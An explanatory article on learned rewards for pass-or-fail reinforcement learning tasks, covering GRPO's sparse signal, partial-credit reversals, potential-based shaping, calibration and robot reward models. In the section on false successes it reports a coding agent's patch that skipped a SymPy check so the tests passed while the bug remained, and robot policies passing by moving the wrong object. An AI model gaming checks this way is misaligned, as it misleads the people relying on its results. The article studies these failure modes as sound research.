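# Learned Rewards for Pass-or-Fail Tasks: Partial Credit, Near-Misses and Calibration

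## What is a pass-or-fail task, and why learn a reward for one?

In a pass-or-fail task, the goal is either met at the end or not, and coming close counts as failure. Developers often train robots and coding systems on such tasks with reinforcement learning, in which the system tries a task many times, receives a number (the reward) for each try, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned higher numbers. The simplest reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A learned reward replaces or supplements that number with the output of a trained model, often one that gives credit for partial progress.

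Two tasks of this kind come up often in the research. One is putting a peg into a hole. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to do this with as little as 0.02 mm of clearance. The arm starts with the peg already in its gripper. It corrects its position and rotation, lowers the peg, and adjusts its motion using force readings from its fingertips. An insertion succeeds when the peg reaches a set depth and meets the alignment criteria. A peg that rests on the rim or jams halfway down counts as a failure.

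The other task is fixing a bug. SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. In one, the kernS function in SymPy, an algebra library, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable before giving it a value. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands, receives the bug report and the code and submits a patch. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the patch is then tested with two sets of tests that the agent doesn't see. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For this bug, one of them checks that kernS returns the right formula for that input. The pass-to-pass tests pass on the original code and must still pass after the change. The patch passes only if every test in both sets passes.

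In both cases, the *policy* is the system being trained, which chooses the arm's motions or writes the patch. An *attempt* is one complete try. For coding, *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a full run that starts from the original repository and ends once the tests have graded the patch. Other papers call it a rollout, a trajectory or an episode. The *pass-or-fail criterion* is the true condition for success, such as the bug being gone. The *checker* is the procedure that gives the verdict in practice, such as a test suite or a few lines of simulator code that compare the peg's depth with a threshold. Its verdict is sometimes wrong. A *reward model* is a trained model that scores attempts, either in place of the checker or alongside it.

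### Why the plain verdict is a faithful reward

Suppose a policy passes a fraction p of its attempts. Its average reward is then

1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p,

which is its success rate. The only way to raise the average is to pass more often, at least as the checker counts passes. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, make the same point about language models. With a 0-or-1 reward, the classic training algorithm REINFORCE maximises the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the questions.

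A reward built from anything else loses this guarantee. Ma and colleagues tried a common hand-written reward that gave the arm credit for reducing the distance between points on the peg and their final positions. It encouraged the arm to push down before lining up the peg, and on a hexagonal peg the success rate stayed near zero throughout training. With a reward that gave credit for depth only as alignment improved, the success rate reached 98.2%. Both rewards gave *partial credit*, which is any reward above the minimum for an attempt that does not pass. Whether partial credit helps or misleads therefore depends on how it is built.

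### What the plain verdict costs

A pass-or-fail verdict contains little information. A coding agent may take dozens of steps and get back a single digit. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a signal at the end cannot show whether a given action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier progress.

Group-relative training makes this cost easy to calculate. Its best-known form is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which works like this:

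1. The current policy makes a group of G attempts at the same task, say 16.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, r₁ to r₁₆.
3. Each attempt gets an *advantage*: its reward minus the group's mean reward m, divided by the group's standard deviation s.

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

4. An update makes the actions in attempts with positive advantages more likely and those in attempts with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

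A rare success has a strong effect on the policy. If 8 of the 16 attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one passes, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so that pass gets +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the goal slightly. In an idealised case with very large groups, Davis and Recht calculate that GRPO maximises the arcsine of the square root of p instead of p itself. The two rise together, so the best policy for any single task stays the same. Across tasks, however, a small gain in success rate counts about five times as much on a task the policy passes 1% of the time as on one it passes half the time. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this goal to plain p, and some developers leave the division out.

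The method works when passes are reasonably common. Liufu and colleagues trained a small language model on 4,518 coding tasks with a variant of GRPO that compares each attempt with the other seven in its group. The model's first-attempt success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 problems, rose from 27.9% to 38.9%.

But if every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if every attempt passes. In either case the group gives the policy no direction in which to change. For independent attempts, *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as

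pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

For a policy that succeeds 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.99¹⁶, so about 85% of groups contain no pass and provide no learning signal. By a formula in *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the policy needs about 108 attempts on average to produce one group with mixed results. Increasing the group size to 64 lowers the share with no pass to 53%, but because each group is four times as large, the average number of attempts needed for a mixed group rises to about 135. These figures assume that every task has the same 1% success rate. If the successes cluster in a few easy tasks, even more groups are uninformative.

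Losses this large occur in practice. Deng and colleagues trained robot policies in simulation, and on a pot-lifting task, standard GRPO discarded 70% of its earliest batches of attempts. In *TreeFlex* (2026), two methods for training coding agents started from the same 500 tasks. One method got both passes and failures on 217 tasks and the other on 191, while on half of the 500 neither method got both. In *MAG* (2026), agents working on live websites never succeeded even once on most tasks. Ten tries at plain GRPO, with various changes to the rewards and the order of tasks, brought no lasting gain.

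*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) isolates the problem in a toy experiment where a policy had to find a three-colour passcode. With one passcode, the policy succeeded 60% of the time before training, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. With another, groups of 256 attempts contained no successes, and the success rate stayed at zero. The second passcode was no longer than the first, but the untrained policy almost never produced it. Davis and Recht conclude more generally that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no refinement of these algorithms will help.

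### Two reasons to learn a reward

Sparse signal is one reason to learn a reward. If a score ranks better failures above worse ones, a policy can learn even from a group of 16 failures. Deng and colleagues added a small bonus, worth at most 0.2, for not bumping into other objects. Every pass still outranked every failure, and the policies matched the peak success of standard GRPO with 22% to 56% fewer attempts. They computed the bonus from contact forces in the simulator, but a vision-language model that judged contacts from images could also supply it, with somewhat smaller gains. Random bonuses also helped early in training, apparently just by breaking ties, but those gains were unstable, so it does matter what the score measures.

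The other reason to learn a reward is that a task may have no automatic checker. A simulator tracks the peg's exact position, but a real kitchen has no built-in way to check whether a pan is clean or a drawer is fully shut. Zhang and colleagues note that the relevant information is usually noisy, incomplete or missing outside simulators and specially instrumented set-ups. Code has the same problem when a repository lacks good tests. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) call test results the most faithful reward for bug fixing, but add that running a whole repository's tests is resource-intensive and that security flaws often have no reliable test. One substitute is a *learned verifier*, a reward model that evaluates finished code without running it.

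For robots, a common substitute is an image classifier. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained one for each of four real insertion tasks, on about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of anything else. To label the images, an operator drove the arm and held down a button while the task was complete. During training, the policy received a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeded 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

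Such a classifier solves only the second problem, because its reward is as sparse as a checker's. Johannsmeier and Narang compensated for the sparse reward with human demonstrations and corrections. *TaRL* (2026) addresses the sparsity itself. A person labelled 90 successful and 90 failed attempts for each of two real tasks, and a model trained on touch data added a running estimate of progress. Compared with using the human verdicts alone, adding this estimate raised success by 45 percentage points at picking up a peg and by 10 at inserting it.

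### Progress, probability and verdict

Reward models often output a number between 0 and 1, and that number can mean quite different things. A *progress score* estimates how much of the task is done. A *success probability* is the chance that the attempt passes, or will pass, given what has been observed so far. The *verdict* is the checker's pass or fail. Here is how they might look at four moments in a peg insertion, with invented numbers:

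| Moment | Progress score | Success probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg lined up above the hole | 0.3 | 0.9 | None yet |
| Peg wedged three-quarters of the way down | 0.75 | 0.05 | None yet |
| Time runs out with the peg still wedged | 0.75 | 0 | Fail |
| Peg fully seated | 1 | 1 | Pass |

From the first row to the second, progress rises but the chance of success drops sharply. The chance of success also depends on the policy, whereas progress describes only the task. If the peg is wedged, one policy may have no chance of succeeding, while another that has learned to back off and try again may succeed routinely.

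In coding, the usual measure of progress is the *test pass rate*, the fraction of a problem's tests that a patch passes. A patch that passes nine of ten tests has a pass rate of 0.9 but still fails the task. A learned verifier that has not seen the test results might reasonably give the same patch a success probability of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues found that robot reward models mix these quantities, with some outputs estimating progress directly and others estimating the likelihood of completion but still being used as progress scores.

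### Near-misses and wrong verdicts

A *near-miss* is a failed attempt that resembles a success or stops just short of one. In peg insertion, a typical near-miss is holding the peg at the correct height but beside the hole. A reward based on distance scores this highly, so a policy can learn to stay there without ever trying to insert the peg. *Robotic Object Insertion with a Soft Wrist through Sim-to-Real Privileged Training* (2024) therefore ended training attempts early, with a penalty, when the peg strayed too far from its target. In coding, near-misses can make up most of the failures. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) covers 83 failed runs by one model. The median run passed 86% of the tests for the requested change, and in 84% of the runs, the patch broke nothing that had worked before.

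A *false success* is a failed attempt that a checker or reward model accepts. Deng and colleagues found one in a simulated task where a robot arm had to lift a can and place it beside a pot. The checker tested only the objects' final positions, so some policies passed by pushing the pot over to the can instead. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a coding case, again from SymPy. The library wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. An agent's patch skipped the check in that mode. This removed the error and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

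A near-miss becomes a false success only if it is judged a success. To make that less likely, Johannsmeier and Narang included near-misses, such as parts that were not fully inserted or sat unevenly, among their classifier's examples of failure.

A *false failure* is a successful attempt that a checker or reward model rejects. With a threshold of 0.85, a fully seated peg that the classifier scored at 0.8, perhaps because of poor lighting, would receive no reward. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a coding example. One problem requires a tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions. A correct patch that uses any other function name fails with an import error.

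## When does partial credit change which behaviour is best?

With partial credit, a policy that never completes the task can earn more on average than one that usually completes it. This can happen even when the scores are correct and every pass earns more than every failure.

### The reversal condition

Take two policies for the peg task. Policy A pushes the peg most of the way down, stops there every time and earns a near-miss reward of c. Policy B goes for full depth. It passes with probability p and earns 1. Otherwise it knocks the peg out of line and earns a smaller reward, u. The average rewards are

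A: c

B: p × 1 + (1 − p) × u

so A earns more when

c > p + (1 − p)u.

With c = 0.9, p = 0.6 and u = 0.2, A's average reward is 0.9 and B's is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Training that maximises average reward therefore favours A, which never passes, over B, which passes 60% of the time. B would have to pass on more than (c − u)/(1 − u) = 87.5% of its attempts to overtake A. In coding, A could be a patch that always passes nine tests out of ten, and B a rewrite that fixes the bug six times in ten but otherwise breaks most of the tests.

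An obvious remedy is to add a bonus b to the reward for passing. B then earns p(1 + b) + (1 − p)u, which exceeds c when

b > (c − p − (1 − p)u) / p.

In the example, the bonus must exceed 0.22/0.6, or about 0.37, to restore the right order. The bonus needed depends on p, however, and if B passed only 5% of the time, it would have to exceed 13.2. Partial credit is usually added because success is rare, which is also when a fixed bonus is most likely to be too small. The condition describes only which of the two behaviours the reward favours, so a policy that adopts A's behaviour may still move on to something better later in training.

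Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, work out how far such a reversal can go in a real system. They trained coding agents on generated computer tasks, such as rebuilding a retail database from damaged files. Each task is built from a known correct answer, so a program can compare the agent's files with that answer after every turn and compute a progress score, Φ, from 0 to 1. An attempt earns 0.25 times its final Φ, plus 1 if it passes, so a pass is worth 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25.

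Under this rule, a policy with a lower pass rate can earn more only if the gap in pass rates is below 0.25/1.25, or 20 percentage points, and its failures end much closer to completion than the other policy's. For policies A and B above, A would earn 0.225, and B would earn more if it passed at least 15% of the time.

Twenty points is a wide margin on hard tasks. Before training, the larger of Hu and colleagues' two main models solved only 3.2% of the tasks, so most early differences between policies would be smaller than that margin. They reply that the strict pass rates they report would expose any distortion. On a separate benchmark of 18 tasks, their smaller model passed 7% of attempts after training with partial credit and 6% after training on the verdict alone. With five attempts per task, that is a difference of about one attempt. The result shows no reversal but cannot rule out a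 small one.

### Lingering

The reversal happens only if B sometimes fails. If B always passed, it would receive a reward of 1 and beat A. A second fault occurs even without any risk of failure, when developers give the progress score as a reward at every step instead of once at the end.

Suppose the peg is almost fully seated, with a progress score of 0.9, and 50 steps remain. The policy can finish on the next step with certainty, which ends the attempt and earns 1. If it waits, it earns 0.9 fifty times, or 45. Many algorithms use a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, but this reduces the problem without removing it. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, waiting forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, so the reward for finishing would have to exceed 90 to make finishing the better choice.

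Hu and colleagues gave the agent Φ as a reward after every turn. Attempts became longer, and more of them reached the model's text limit before the agent submitted its work.

Rewarding only steps forward has a similar flaw. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a simulated bicycle rider. They rewarded the rider for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen gives a toy version in which each move subtracts 1 from the reward, each move towards the goal also adds 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. One move forward and one back gives a net reward of 1, so with enough time, going back and forth earns more reward than reaching the goal.

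### Potential-based shaping

The circling stops paying if each step back costs as much as the matching step forward earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method. They give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A state is the full situation at one moment, such as the positions of the arm and the peg, and a progress score can serve as the potential. When the policy moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

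γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an attempt of n steps, with each later reward discounted by another factor of γ, these extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The potential of each state in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the two ends remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero when the attempt ends, the first term disappears. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose. Every policy's average reward therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

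Here is how this works for two peg insertions, with γ = 1 for simplicity and zero potential at the end:

| Move | Peg ends up wedged | Peg ends up seated |
|---|---|---|
| Start (0) to lined up (0.3) | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Lined up (0.3) to three-quarters down (0.75) | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Three-quarters down (0.75) to end (0) | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Verdict | 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | **0** | **1** |

Both attempts gain partial credit along the way and then lose it, so their total rewards match their pass-or-fail results. Policies A and B from the first example would average 0 and 0.6, their true pass rates.

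The discount factor inside the formula also removes the incentive to linger. With γ = 0.99, staying in a state with potential 0.9 earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step, a small charge for waiting. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, examine what happens if a developer leaves γ out and pays the plain change in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the algorithm still discounts later rewards. Over a very long attempt, the total becomes

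−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The policy now earns reward for the time it spends in high-progress states. This is milder than giving the full score at every step, because a finish that is certain to succeed still adds a little progress and is therefore better than waiting. A risky finish may not be, since a slip would lose progress that waiting would have kept. When Tan and colleagues removed the policy-invariant form of the reward from their system, its average success rate on three real robot tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. The robots learned to reach states that were "good enough" and then stalled.

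### Why the best policy doesn't change

We can also see the result by looking at single decisions. In reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) is the average total reward after taking action a in state s. Klassen shows that shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in that state, the best action doesn't change. This subtraction applies under any policy, so near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

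Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, adding potential-based shaping rewards produces the same updates as starting with different estimates of Q. A good potential therefore has the same effect as better initial estimates. The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy. In an undiscounted pass-or-fail task, that value is the best achievable chance of passing from that state, which is one reason to learn estimates of success probability.

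Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any other added reward may change which policy is best unless one assumes more about the task. Porteus had published a similar invariance result in 1975, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*.

### Why the potential must end at zero

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the role of the final potential with a choice between two endings. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it favours the first for any γ above about 0.1, even though that ending's original reward is 0.

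Partial credit can change which behaviour is best because the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on where an attempt ends, which differs between policies. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no extra reward on the last move, but that leaves a similar term containing the potential of the previous state. The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, including when it runs out of time, even if the same state keeps its ordinary potential in attempts that continue past it.

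The robot system in *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule. It uses a learned progress score as the potential and, in the simulation experiments, drops the next state's potential whenever an attempt finishes or reaches the time limit. On three real insertion tasks, the method reached an average success rate of 60.0% after 30 minutes of training, compared with 23.3% for the plain verdict.

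### The cost of treating all failures alike

Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode has a drawback for pass-or-fail tasks. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only the goal gives a reward, every attempt that misses it then has the same total. A near-miss again scores the same as a hopeless failure.

This has little effect on an algorithm that learns the value of each action, like the one Nie and colleagues used in simulation, because the extra rewards still arrive at different steps and give it something to learn from early on. It is a serious problem for group-relative training that compares whole attempts, because a group of failures from the same start still gives no signal, and shaping therefore hasn't fixed the problem that called for partial credit.

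Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final potential on purpose. They checked 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the database task. All 192 attempts failed, but the final progress scores differed within every group. The drawback is the possible reversal of up to 20 points described above. For methods that rank attempts by total reward, a total that distinguishes between failures is no longer guaranteed to rank policies in the same order as the pass rate.

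### What practical systems change

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the theorem holds, and the best policy stays the same, even if the potential is inaccurate or changes during training, provided that it is zero at the end of each episode. This makes the method attractive for learned progress scores, which are often inaccurate. But several of the theorem's other conditions are easy to violate in practice.

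For shaping to preserve the best policy for the actual task, the ordinary reward has to be the true verdict. Tan and colleagues wanted robots to train without a person watching, so their system declares success when the learned progress score reaches 0.95. Shaping then preserves the best policy for that learned verdict. If the model gives 0.96 to a peg that is slightly short of full depth, the robot receives the full reward for a false success, and this reward does not cancel out as the shaping terms do.

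Their proof also lets the length of the attempt go to infinity, which makes the leftover term vanish. In a real attempt of 100 steps with γ = 0.99, a final potential of 1 still adds 0.37 unless the developer sets that potential to zero.

Training software can also interfere with the guarantee. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) discusses when the guarantee still holds under reward normalisation and with replay buffers, which store old moves so that an algorithm can learn from them again. If the reward model changes during training, a buffer can mix moves scored with different potentials, and their terms may not cancel. Nie and colleagues avoid this by freezing the reward model before the policy starts to learn.

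Some developers want to change which policy is best. *AtlasVA* (2026) describes a system for agents that act on images. The system rewards undiscounted changes in a closeness score and subtracts a penalty for entering dangerous places. The penalty is not potential-based because it is meant to make a safer route better than a risky shortcut.

Finally, the theorem covers which policy is best, but not whether training finds it or how quickly. Nie and colleagues used the same shaping formula with several versions of their learned potential on four simulated tasks. The average success rate at the end of training was 74.7% with the best version, 17.9% with the worst, and 27.1% with the pass-or-fail verdict alone. Results varied widely between runs, so the worst version may not be worse than no shaping, but the formula clearly doesn't make up for a poor potential.

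### What a calibrated final score guarantees

Shaping keeps partial credit from affecting the total. Another approach replaces the pass-or-fail verdict with a single score at the end of the attempt, chosen so that its average is still correct.

Suppose the reward model sees an observation o at the end of an attempt, such as a camera image or a finished patch, and its score is exactly the probability of a pass given that observation. The average score is then

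Σ P(o) × P(pass | o) = Σ P(o and pass) = P(pass),

where the sums run over all possible observations. The average score equals the pass rate, so it gives the policy the same average reward as the true verdict would. Calibration by score is enough for this. If half of a policy's attempts score 0.8 and half score 0.1, and these groups pass 80% and 10% of the time, both the average score and the pass rate are 0.45. Calibration doesn't make a score informative, however. A score of 0.45 for every attempt would also be calibrated, and it would give training nothing to work with.

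The guarantee applies only to the policy whose attempts supplied the probabilities. Suppose policy B makes 100 attempts. In 60 the peg is fully seated, in 10 it is lodged at a slight angle that the camera can't detect, and in 30 it is lying on the table. Of the 70 attempts that look seated, 60 pass, so the calibrated score for that image is 60/70, or about 0.86. A peg on the table scores 0. B's average score is 0.7 × 60/70 = 0.6, which equals its pass rate.

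Now suppose policy A leaves the peg at that slight angle every time. Its attempts all look seated, so the same reward model gives them an average of 0.86. Its pass rate is zero, so the ranking is reversed again.

Calibrating on a mixture of both policies does not solve this. With 100 attempts from each, 170 look seated and 60 of those pass, so the calibrated score for that image falls to 0.35. The average score over all 200 attempts is 0.3, which matches the overall pass rate. But A still averages 0.35 and B only 0.25, so the score ranks the policies in the wrong order even though it is perfectly calibrated on the pooled attempts.

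A score can lose its calibration as the policy learns because the observation leaves out details that determine whether an attempt passes. If the reward model had the peg's exact depth and angle, every attempt would have a pass probability of 0 or 1, whichever policy produced it. With a camera image, the probability depends on how often the policy produces failed attempts that look like passes, and training changes that frequency.

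### When progress is high and the chance of success is zero

A calibrated score can also look wrong next to a progress score even when both are correct. If the peg is still wedged when time runs out, its progress score stays at 0.75, but its success probability is 0 because the attempt is over. Nie and colleagues make the related point that a failed attempt in training data can retain partial progress, so failure alone doesn't show that progress was lost.

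In one group of eight attempts at Hu and colleagues' database task, an agent built a complete and correct database but reached its text limit before submitting it. Its progress score was 1, but it failed because only submitted work could pass. Under their reward it earned 0.25, more than either of the two agents in the group that submitted their work, both with incomplete databases.

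## How are reward models for robot tasks built?

The simplest reward model for a robot task is a success classifier, which learns from examples labeled only as success or failure. Johannsmeier and Narang trained image classifiers of this kind for their insertion tasks. Newer reward models learn from richer labels, such as how far through a video each frame comes, which of two attempts is better, or what went wrong. The type of label largely determines what a model learns about near-misses.

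### Success as a question about a video

A classifier trained for one task and one camera position often fails when either changes. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) sought a more general detector by framing success detection as question answering, a format they call SuccessVQA. They used a robot arm that inserted and removed gears of three sizes. They gave a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, a short video clip and a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" They trained the model on about 100,000 demonstrations in which people had marked the frames where the task was complete.

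With the usual camera, classifiers built for each task were slightly better than the video model at judging insertions. Their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures) was 98% to 99%, compared with 94% to 96% for the video model. With a different camera, the classifiers fell to 78%, 53% and 51% for the three gear sizes, where guessing gives 50%, while the video model stayed at about 90%. A model trained in the same way did worse on tasks missing from its training data, reaching only 59% in a simulated house, while people reached about 88%.

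The model trains on some near-misses, because clips that stop just before the gear is inserted are labeled "no". A gear still on the table gets the same label, so the label doesn't show how close a clip came to success.

### Time as a progress label

Labelling the progress in every frame by hand would take a lot of work. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gets these labels automatically from successful demonstrations. If a video has T frames, frame t gets a progress score of t/T, so the halfway point of the video counts as the halfway point of the task. The reward model learns to predict this fraction from the instruction and the frames so far.

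The fraction measures time, however, so near-misses get high scores when the decisive step is quick and comes last. Suppose a demonstration lasts 100 frames, and the robot spends the first 90 picking up the peg and lining it up. A peg resting on the rim looks like frame 90 and earns about 0.9, although the insertion has barely begun.

Successful demonstrations also contain no failures, so ReWiND creates artificial ones in two ways. It pairs a video with the instruction for a different task and sets the target to 0 for every frame. The basic training loss is then

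Σ (score at frame t − t/T)² + Σ (score at frame t of a mismatched video)².

It also rewinds videos by stopping a demonstration at a random frame and playing the few frames before it backwards. If the robot has just picked up a cup, it appears to drop the cup in the reversed part. For a 100-frame video that stops at frame 60 and rewinds by 20, the target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40.

The model learns from rewound videos to lower its score when a robot undoes its progress. However, every frame still comes from a successful attempt, so the videos can show a peg leaving the hole but not one jammed at an angle.

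Zhang, Luo and colleagues had a person, rather than the progress score, decide when a task was complete, because the range of scores varied between new tasks and no single threshold would have worked. Tan and colleagues' system, by contrast, relies on a fixed threshold.

### Robometer: comparing two attempts

Time labels don't work for failed attempts. If a peg goes halfway in, slips out and ends up on the table, the last frame shouldn't get a score of 1, but it is hard to say what the other frames should get. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ROBOMETER* by asking only which of two attempts is better.

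Their reward model, Robometer, is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on about a million videos of 21 kinds of robot, along with some of people. Each training example contains an instruction and two videos, both cut to eight frames so that length doesn't give away which attempt is better. The model has three outputs:

- a progress score for each frame of the first video;
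- a success probability for each of those frames;
- the probability that the first attempt is better than the second.

The first two outputs depend only on the instruction and the frames so far, so a robot can use them during an attempt. Only the comparison needs a second video.

Training minimises the sum of three losses, with equal weights:

L = L_prog + L_succ + L_pref.

The progress loss uses the same t/T targets as ReWiND, but divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins. If two neighbouring bins have their centres at 0.65 and 0.75, a target of 0.68 becomes 70% on the lower bin and 30% on the upper one. The model predicts a probability for each bin, and the loss is the average cross-entropy over the frames:

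L_prog = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ (target share of bin i) × log(predicted share of bin i).

The final score is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the bins centred at 0.35 and 0.95, the score is 0.65, which matches neither.

The success loss has a target s of 0 before the task is complete and 1 afterwards. With ŝ as the predicted probability, each frame contributes

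−[s log ŝ + (1 − s) log(1 − ŝ)]

to L_succ. Liang and colleagues give extra weight to whichever class is rarer, which can pull the output away from the true success rate.

Many recordings continue after the robot has finished. The team therefore watched ten videos from each data source, marked when the task was complete, and set one cut-off for the whole source. They also excluded frames just before completion from the success loss, because these are often ambiguous. This removes some noise, but the success output then gets no direct training on the frames of successful attempts that look most like near-misses.

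For the comparison loss, y is 1 if the first attempt is better and 0 if the second is, and q is the model's probability that the first is better:

L_pref = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)].

The pairs come in three kinds. Some contain two attempts at the same task with different results, such as a success and a failure. Others contain attempts at two different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them. The rest contain a normal video and a rewound version of it.

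Liang and colleagues can use failed attempts without progress labels. When the first video shows a failure, they skip the progress loss and train the model on the comparison between the two videos. For this, they only need to know that the other attempt went better.

A comparison teaches the model that a near-miss is worse than a success, but not by how much. It also trains the progress score only indirectly, through the parts of the network that the outputs share. Even so, the effect on the progress score was large. Liang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks that were not in the training data:

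| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts | Final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and success labels only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| With comparisons, but no real failures | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The ranking measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without comparisons, the model fit successful videos almost perfectly but scored failures only 0.11 lower than successes on average. A good fit to successful videos is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model scores failures.

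On real robots in settings absent from the training data, the full model's ranking score was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the best competing model. Its average gap between successes and failures was 0.32. Removing rewound videos reduced this gap to 0.15, a bigger drop than from removing either of the other types of pair. These averages cover failures of all kinds, so the gap for near-misses alone may be smaller.

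Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to train a real robot arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. At each step before success, the reward was −1 plus the progress score. Waiting at a score of 0.9 therefore gave a reward of −0.1 per step, so the arm gained nothing by lingering. An attempt ended as a success when the success probability rose above 0.6.

In about 40 minutes of training with Robometer, the arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85%. With RoboReward, a competing reward model, it reached 55%. On a second task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward did not improve it. The robot often dropped the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave these near-misses full marks. Each result comes from 20 trials. The comparison also puts RoboReward at a disadvantage, because its developers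 designed it to score finished attempts, not to give rewards at every step.

### RoboReward: five levels and altered instructions

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained vision-language models to give a single score at the end of an attempt:

1. Nothing relevant to the task has changed.
2. There is a small change towards the goal.
3. There is good progress, but the result misses a major requirement or several requirements.
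4. The result is nearly right but misses one minor requirement.
5. The result meets every requirement.

This scale gives near-misses their own level, but that level depends on what counts as a minor error. The labelling instructions list small errors in orientation or placement as possible examples. That makes sense for putting a plate on a table, but the same small error can make a peg insertion fail, so a failed attempt that leaves the peg resting on the rim might score 4 out of 5.

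Most of the videos show successful demonstrations. To get lower-scoring examples without filming new failures, Lee and colleagues kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows full success if that was the instruction, partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and no progress if it was to clean the pot. A language model wrote instructions for scores of 1 to 4, and another model checked them against the video.

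They also kept the original instruction but cut successful videos short, so that a video might end with the peg above the hole or partway down. The same checking model then removed examples whose scores didn't fit the scale.

The two methods produce different kinds of near-miss. A changed instruction tests whether the model accounts for a requirement in the text, such as the right object or location. A shortened video shows a task that was going well but is unfinished. Neither shows a physical mistake such as a jammed peg. To include real mistakes, Lee and colleagues added more than 7,000 human-scored robot attempts from the RoboArena collection.

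To see what the artificial failures contributed, they trained the smaller version of RoboReward on different data. The table gives the average error on the five-point scale:

| Training data | All test data | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on artificial failures greatly reduced the overall error, but most of the test groups contain artificial failures made in the same way. It made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. RoboArena covers only one type of robot, so training on artificial failures may still help with real failures on other types.

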